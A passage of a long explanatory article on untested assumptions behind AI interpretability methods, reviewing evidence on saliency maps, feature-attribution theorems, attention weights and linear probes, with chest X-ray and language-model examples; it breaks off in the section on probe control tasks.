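# Hidden assumptions in AI interpretability methods: how they were tested and how to audit them

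## Interpretability methods and the assumptions behind them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its methods can produce, for example, a heat map laid over an image, the accuracy of a small classifier, or a list of labelled features. Researchers need further assumptions to conclude from these results how the network works, and the field relied on several of those assumptions for years before anyone tested them.

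### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, enters it as a grid of about 50,000 brightness values. The first layer multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and each unit that produces one is a neuron. The next layer takes these activations as its input, and so on to the last layer, whose output might be a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of pneumonia.

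Most language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design step by step. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block then processes each position separately. Each block adds its results to the list for that position. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

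Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts from random weights, or from those of an earlier network, compares the output for an example with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over a great many examples. Developers design this process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

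A developer can print every weight in a network, but a single weight means nothing alone because it has its effect only in combination with many others. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a network with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers. Training also rewards correct outputs, however strange the method that produces them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total was above 12. The network instead learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. A pneumonia detector is harder to understand because it is much larger and its task has no exact definition.

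### The families of method

Saliency maps score each part of an input by its supposed importance to the output. Some use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel or word changed slightly. Others remove part of the input and measure how much the output changes. Grad-CAM, common in medical imaging, produces a coarser map by combining the gradient with the activations of a late layer.

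Attention maps show the weights a transformer already computes to mix information from different positions. Ferrando and colleagues note that these weights leave out the size of the quantities they multiply, so a large weight can go with a small contribution. A map can therefore mislead readers, because it looks like a record of which words the model used.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. They then measure its accuracy on new examples. In an intervention, researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output. Ablation removes the activation, and patching replaces it with one from another input. Researchers often use interventions to pick out a circuit, a set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour.

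Feature dictionaries address the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. Verbal descriptions are the newest family of methods. A language model is trained to describe another model's activations in plain words, so its output is already a sentence about what that model is supposedly computing.

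### From output to decision

People use the output of an interpretability method to make a claim about the network, and then someone acts on that claim. The step from output to claim depends on hidden assumptions, which are premises that the step needs but that the people making the claim have not tested. Each family of methods has different hidden assumptions.

| Method | Output | Usual claim | Hidden assumption |
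|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A score for each pixel or word | The network relied on this region | The scores track what the network used |
| Attention map | A mixing weight for each pair of positions | The network relied on these words | A large weight means a large effect |
| Probe | Accuracy in reading a property | The network uses this property | Whatever a probe can read, the network uses |
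| Intervention | A change in the output | This part carries out the behaviour | The altered network still works in its normal way |
| Feature dictionary | A few active entries with labels | The network represents these concepts | The entries match the network's own units |
| Verbal description | A sentence | The network is computing what the sentence describes | The wording depends on the activations, beyond what would sound right anyway |

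In *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning*, Visuña, Yang and colleagues (2022) combined six networks to sort X-rays into COVID-19, viral pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy, with 99% accuracy on 2,989 test images. They then made Grad-CAM heat maps to check that a network had not picked up bias from the training images and "is looking at the lung area". Some of the colour fell outside the lungs, but only a few maps highlighted areas outside the chest, so they concluded that marks beyond the lungs did not decide the outcome. They called the system ready to be applied as a second opinion for doctors. Accuracy was their main evidence, and they described the heat-map analysis as a first approach. But they needed the maps to rule out that the networks succeeded by using something other than signs of disease, which accuracy alone could not do.

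Two hidden assumptions support that use of the maps. The coloured area must mark what the networks used, and a network that uses the lung area must be using signs of disease there. Zech and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt the step from lungs to disease. They trained a network to name the hospital system that an X-ray came from, and for two of the three systems it was right more than 99.9% of the time. It did not need a telltale label in the corner. In a sample of images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), about 36 of the 49 squares in the network's final grid each sufficed to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. And the source predicts the disease: 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a sick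 patient gets a higher score than a healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.)

A heat map can therefore highlight the lungs even when the network is responding to traces of a scanner. This could have happened with the data of Visuña and colleagues, because the healthy and tuberculosis images came from one public collection and the COVID-19 and pneumonia images from another. It is unknown whether their networks used this difference, and the heat maps could not have shown whether they did. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, clinical practices already use saliency maps for quality assurance when AI reads chest X-rays, although Rajpurkar, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, judged them "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

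Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially believed that a saliency map that highlights the right anatomy indicates a sound model, and they tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In one experiment, they selected pneumonia X-rays so that 90% of the sick patients in the training set had been imaged from one direction, then reversed the pattern in the test set. An ordinary network learned the shortcut and scored an AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing. A training method that discouraged reliance on anything outside the regions marked by experts raised the AUC to 0.68, yet the overlap between heat maps and marked regions fell from 0.05 to 0.02 (1 is a perfect match). Another method produced the best overlap but an AUC of only 0.49.

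### Three ways for an assumption to fail

An assumption is *false in general* when it has counterexamples across methods and networks, so nobody can rely on it without separate evidence. One such assumption is that if a method gives a plausible explanation, it must have found something in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

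An assumption is *false in the cases tested* if it failed in particular experiments but might hold elsewhere. For example, Viviano and colleagues found no reliable link between well-placed maps and good performance on real X-rays, but they warn that they used small samples, large shifts between training and test data, and only medical images. Their result is a reason to doubt the assumption for other kinds of networks or images, but it doesn't prove the assumption false there.

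The remaining label, *never shown*, is for assumptions that nobody has suitably tested. The review *Explainable AI in healthcare* describes a study that classified 12,446 CT images of kidneys and applied three explanation methods. The study reported that the explanations could improve transparency and acceptance among clinicians, but it included no quantitative check of whether they matched what the network did. They may well have matched, but readers have no evidence either way.

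Later verdicts on each assumption use these three labels. Where an assumption has held up, the verdict gives the conditions under which it did.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and the missing answer key

The kidney study did not measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce fluent reasons for a network's decision whether or not those reasons played any part in it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome,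 because it encourages unwarranted trust.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because they don't already know how the network reached its decision. For the same reason, they cannot write down the correct explanations in advance. A radiologist's outline of a lesion cannot serve as the correct explanation, because it marks what the network *should* have used, whereas a faithful map of a mistaken decision should show what led the network to make the mistake.

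An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

Researchers can sometimes design a problem so that they know the correct explanation in advance. Viviano and colleagues made artificial images in which the network had to count crosses, but the position of a small box also revealed the answer during training. On those images, networks with better saliency maps also performed better on new data. This relationship disappeared on real X-rays, so findings from problems with known answers may not hold when the answer is unknown.

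Most tests of faithfulness are proxies that rest on their own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three in the tests in use. Some researchers assume that two models with the same predictions must reason alike, and reject a method that explains them differently. Others assume that similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning, and reject a method whose explanations change sharply when the input barely changes. Researchers testing heat maps often assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. They erase the highest-scoring words and expect the decision to change. All three assumptions are open to dispute, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse them. For example, two programs can return identical answers using different methods. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness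 as an open validation problem, since conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic will always find an input where the explanation fails. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on verbal descriptions of activations, adopts this graded view and also requires that the check be able to show the explanation is wrong.

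### The random baseline

A random baseline is an easy way to check what an interpretability method produces when there is nothing to find. The researcher runs the same method on a network with random weights, or replaces parts of the method itself with random ones. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, found "significant" responses to human emotion.

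The paper's experiments include probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early transformer. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. However, they did not beat the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights by a statistically significant margin at any layer, though the later layers came closer. A random network still passes on its input words in scrambled form, and a probe can use them. The probes' accuracy was therefore poor evidence that training had given BERT information about sentiment, although the result does not show that the trained model lacks it.

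The paper calls the test "a low bar". Passing it rules out only one alternative explanation, that the output does not depend on what the network learned. Several incompatible explanations may still fit the network equally well, and the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about.

Heat maps on chest X-rays show that last problem. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at the NIH and at hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. Both networks passed the randomization test, because the Grad-CAM maps bore almost no resemblance to the originals when the final layer had random weights. In one of the two, a convolutional network, the maps also fell where a doctor would want them. They were typically 1.55 to 1.67 times as concentrated on the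 chest as an evenly spread map, for both correct and wrong findings.

That concentration distinguished correct findings from wrong ones no better than a coin toss at the NIH (AUC 0.484) and Stanford (0.487). In the Hanoi data its AUC was 0.618, below the 0.685 for the network's own confidence. When Chapagai and colleagues added the map score to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the NIH, they could rule out an AUC gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

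## Does a saliency map show what the trained network uses?

The randomization test that the chest X-ray maps passed became well known in 2018, when researchers at Google Brain ran it on the saliency methods then in common use. Some of the clearest-looking maps depended very little on what the network had learned.

### How the methods compute a map

Let S(x) be the network's score for a class, where x is the list of pixel values. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like noise. Another problem is saturation. Once the network's confidence in its answer is near its maximum, a small change to a decisive pixel hardly changes the score, so that pixel's gradient is close to zero.

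Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value: x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Integrated Gradients also uses a baseline x̄, usually a black image, which represents the absence of any signal. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The resulting scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness.

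Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. The calculation works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Image networks commonly use a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At each ReLU unit, the ordinary calculation passes on the signal R from the layer above only if the unit's activation f > 0. Guided Backpropagation also requires R > 0, so it discards all negative signals.

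Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of coarse grids. It averages the gradient of S over each grid to get a weight for that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail.

A user who sees a crisp outline of a bird in a saliency map will usually conclude that the network recognised the bird by those parts of the picture. This assumes that the outline appears because the network relied on those parts, but a method could also draw the outline from the picture alone.

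### An example with two inputs

Suppose a trained model computes f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, and the input is x = (0, 5). An untrained model of the same form has random weights −1 and 4.

| Map at x = (0, 5) | Trained weights (3, −2) | Random weights (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −2) | (−1, 4) |
| Gradient times input | (0, −10) | (0, 20) |
| Gradient times input, absolute value | (0, 10) | (0, 20) |

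The gradient map changes completely, and the larger entry moves from x₁ to x₂. Gradient times input gives x₁ a score of zero under any weights, because x₁ is zero. Heat-map software often takes absolute values and scales the largest to 1. Both gradient-times-input maps then become (0, 1), so a viewer cannot tell the trained model from the random one. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input here.

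The scores correctly measure each input's contribution relative to an input of zeros. In the trained model, x₂ lowered the output by 10 and x₁ contributed nothing. The model still depends on x₁, since raising it by 1 would add 3 to the output. The comparison also shows that the sign of a score matters, because x₂ scores −10 with the trained weights and +20 with the random ones.

### The 2018 randomization tests

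In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and measured how much its saliency maps changed. In the cascading test, they randomized the top layer, then the next layer down as well, and so on until the whole network was random. They also randomized each layer on its own, leaving the others as trained.

The largest network was Inception v3, which had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs and was randomized in 17 blocks. The others were small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). Some were convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image, and the rest were fully connected.

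Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by the rank correlation between their pixel scores, computed once with the signs kept and once on absolute values. For the ImageNet maps, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions. Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all four measures.

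The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. In another example, the Guided Backpropagation map for an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was practically indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights.

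Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. When Adebayo and colleagues measured SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

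The second kind of test randomized the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images and trained networks on them to more than 95% training accuracy. These networks memorized the shuffled labels and did no better than chance on new images. If a method explains how images relate to their correct labels, its maps for these networks should differ from its maps for networks trained on the correct labels.

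The gradient maps changed substantially, as did the maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM's maps also changed, becoming more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores switched sign, but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

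"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector involves no trained network, yet its pictures looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps and highlighted the parts of the object that a viewer would expect to matter.

Edges can appear in a saliency map even when the network's weights are random, as a very small network shows. It applies one 3-by-3 filter across the image, passes the results through a ReLU, and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. Within a uniform area, the units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, which changes the gradient and makes the edge visible in the map.

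### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the picture

A few months earlier, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had proved that for a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

The proof follows one small patch of the image. The forward ReLU keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch. These filters are random, but each points at least slightly in the patch's direction, so their average points towards the patch. Guided Backpropagation combines them using only positive weights, because it has discarded the negative signals. The sum therefore reproduces the patch, and the patches together reproduce the image. In the same network, the ordinary gradient uses both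 positive and negative weights, which cancel, so it gives random noise.

The small size of the filters matters. Nie and colleagues estimated that at most about a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, would be needed to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network has no small patches to recover, and even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, it gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

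The theorem covers random networks. In a trained network, the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and the Guided Backpropagation map shows what is left. Nie and colleagues called this partial image recovery. They tested it on VGG-16, a trained image classifier, by computing maps for two different classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The gradient maps differed far more between classes than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map greatly but hardly changed the Guided Backpropagation map.

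### Disputes over the tests

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that maps from random and trained networks were similar, both visually and when measured. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped create Integrated Gradients, objected to the method's poor result. Their reply, *A Note about* (2018), attributed the finding to two choices in the analysis.

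The first was the treatment of black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left the black pixels out, the correlation after randomization fell to about 0.4. A larger fall was unlikely, because the formula multiplies by the input, and two sets of random scores multiplied by the same image correlate at about 0.42.

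The second choice was to take absolute values. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero.

The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reported signed and unsigned results, and the signed ones agree with Sundararajan and Taly. Integrated Gradients scores do depend on the trained weights, but a picture drawn from the scores' absolute values can hide this. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that visualizations needed more work and did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

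Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication by the input and ran the cascading test again on Inception. The maps then looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM with the originals was about half what it was with the multiplier. On a BERT model that classified film reviews, Integrated Gradients was sensitive to the weights in both cases. For text, the method adds up the scores across the list of numbers that represents each word, so the effects of the multiplier largely cancel. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier, which is an easy check on maps of this kind.

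Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit. But a map for a random network might highlight it too. If the two maps look alike, the task may be the cause, rather than a fault in the method.

They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The Guided Backpropagation and gradient maps both highlighted the relevant object and looked different from the maps of a random network.

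Guided Backpropagation can therefore respond to training. This fits Nie and colleagues' theory that the trained convolutional layers determine which patches survive. But Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example maps, and the failures on ordinary photographs still stand. They agreed that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it, but concluded that the randomization test, when run on suitable tasks, may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

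Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between randomization tests and a test based on blurring. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, blurred the regions each map scored highest, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which had all ranked above it under randomization. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method some of these researchers had helped develop.

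They gave two reasons why the randomization test can mislead. One is that noise raises the score. A method that outputs random numbers produces a different map each time, so it scores almost perfectly while explaining nothing. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they score well.

The other reason is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond strongly to some regions and weakly to others, and strong activations are likely to dominate the output even after passing through random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. So a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

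Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether a map responds to randomization but cannot rank the methods that pass. Their own blurring test is also inconclusive because, as they acknowledge, it feeds the network partly implausible images and its result depends on how the researcher alters them.

A saliency map that highlights the object does not necessarily show the network's reasons. Guided Backpropagation produces such maps even for networks with random weights, edge detectors produce them without a network, and maps on chest X-rays highlighted the right place even for wrong findings. For the gradient and Grad-CAM, the tests support the weaker claim that their maps depend on the trained weights.

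### What the scores can predict

Users often want to know how a model's output would change if the input were different. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and hospital staff may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

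The theorem covers methods that are both complete, as defined above, and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score equals the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

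Two models with one input each, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², show the problem. Both equal 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at an input of x = 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. A user who takes the positive score to mean that increasing x raises the output would be right about f but wrong about g.

The general proof works similarly. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour near the input, then change the function further away to give the score any chosen value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and receive the same score, so no test based on the score can distinguish them.

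They express this using the two error rates of a test. Suppose a user wants to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Specificity is the chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling one, each taken for the worst case among the models allowed. The theorem states:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing by coin flip achieves 0.5 for both. The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and a family of models rich enough to include the bent functions. Ordinary ReLU networks are rich enough, unlike linear models, for which most methods give the right answer.

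A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether networks trained on real data have the same problem, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They found the true answers by changing one feature in small steps, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and rerunning the network after each step. They then used these answers to check the scores' predictions of whether increasing the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

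SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing. So a method can pass the randomization test, as the gradient did, and still fail to predict the effect of a modest change to one pixel.

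The gradient is guaranteed, by definition, to describe how the output responds to small enough changes in the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the exact question and running the model on many altered inputs to answer it. In their example, the question is whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output. About 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is impractical for whole images.

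*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which a single group of features is correlated. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones, which seems sensible for images, where one pixel rarely means anything.

### Attention weights as explanations

Similarly, language researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) noted in *Attention is not Explanation* that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested whether those words were responsible for the output.

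They worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the hidden states. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about news articles.

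If attention explains predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with the gradient and with the change in output after deleting each word. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For the BiLSTMs, average agreement across tasks and classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion. The gradient and deletion generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

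For a simpler network that processes each word separately and takes a weighted average, the agreement between attention and the gradient was 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's hidden states caused the difference. The state at each word carries information from the whole text, so a large weight on that state doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

Jain and Wallace's other experiment changed the attention weights. If the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction, moving attention to other words should change it. For one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In every dataset, they found very different weights that gave nearly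 the same output for many texts. The main exception was patients whom the network classified as diabetic. A few telling words determine that classification, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with other importance measures but disputed the altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. A film review averages 179 tokens, so there are many ways to combine its hidden states into one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might provide one valid explanation among several.

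"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention by forcing every weight to be equal. On a news-sorting task, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper dropped the two news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". It also trained eight more networks per task from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a lot between these networks, which makes the altered weights less remarkable.

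Next they trained whole networks to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining tasks. On IMDb film reviews, for example, such a network used clearly different weights and scored 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902. The weights could not change as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the predictions, except on SST, a dataset of short film-review sentences.

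Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave various sets of weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
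| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model most, except for a near tie on anemia, so they are not arbitrary. The last row needs careful reading because its networks' weights had moved further from the originals than those of the IMDb network described above. On diabetes, the score of the network trained to differ had dropped to 0.690. The one trained to differ on IMDb still scored 0.905, but the simple model did poorly with its weights.

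This test shows that attention picks out words that are informative about the answer, but not that the original network used those words to reach its answer, which is the question of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter made much the same distinction. They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, but that the alternative networks were a reason for caution for anyone looking for the one faithful explanation.

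Later work limits both sides' results. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that a network trained to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to learn similar attention, which makes alternatives look rarer than they are. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the same training method did not produce different attention weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

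For recurrent networks, the assumption that a large weight marks a word responsible for the output was false in the cases tested. It held up better when the network processed each word separately or when a few words determined the answer.

### Attention in transformers

These experiments used small recurrent networks, not transformers. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) planned to use attention maps to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", but their paper, *LLMs Explain't*, instead analyzes what went wrong with their methods.

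An attention map in a late layer labels each position with its input word. A line from "Labradoodle" to "dog" is informative only if those positions still represent those words. Abdelhalim and colleagues traced the activations through the layers and report that by the middle layers, each position had become a mixture of several and was substantially less similar to its original word. They also shuffled the words' representations, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured.

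This is the problem that Jain and Wallace suspected in BiLSTMs. It adds to the problem Ferrando and colleagues described, that attention weights do not reflect the size of what they multiply. But Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either attention finding, so readers cannot judge how much word identity survives or how orderly the disturbed maps were. Their evidence is a reason to distrust late-layer attention maps, but it is not enough to establish that such maps are always wrong. The assumption that a late-layer position still represents its word should be treated as unproven.

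In their second experiment, Abdelhalim and colleagues trained regression models to predict properties of a concept, such as those people list when asked to describe a dog, from BERT's initial representation of the word. Researchers often treat success at this as evidence that the language model has learned the properties. On one dataset of 541 concepts, the score was 0.25, close to the 0.27 that the procedure reached when it predicted the properties from themselves. The score fell to 0.10 when they shuffled the properties and to 0.01 with random numbers.

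The paper describes the shuffled result as nearly the same as the original, but in its own results, shuffling cut the score by more than half on all three datasets. The remaining score does show that a method can score well above zero on meaningless targets because of how the data are distributed. In another test, replacing each concept's correct category with a random one lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. The paper takes this as a sign that the method is insensitive to meaning, but the test left all the other properties intact, so a large drop was unlikely.

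## Does the network use what a probe can read?

The regression models of Abdelhalim and colleagues were a kind of probe, since they predicted properties of a concept from a network's internal numbers. The standard version is the linear probe. To train one for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word is a noun, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network without changing its weights and records the activations h at one layer. The probe computes

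p = σ(w · h + c)

where w holds one weight per activation, c is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and c until p is close to 1 for nouns and close to 0 for other words.

A probe can accurately read a property that the network doesn't use, although researchers have often taken high accuracy as evidence that the network both represents the property and relies on it. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (a, b), and the rest of the network computes 1·a + 0·b. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads b perfectly, but changing b never changes the output. For example, the states (2, 5) and (2, −5) both give 2. You can't tell this from the probe's accuracy, because the probe's training doesn't involve the network's output.

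### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for ELMo, a recurrent language model. Their probes assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a text. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

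| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

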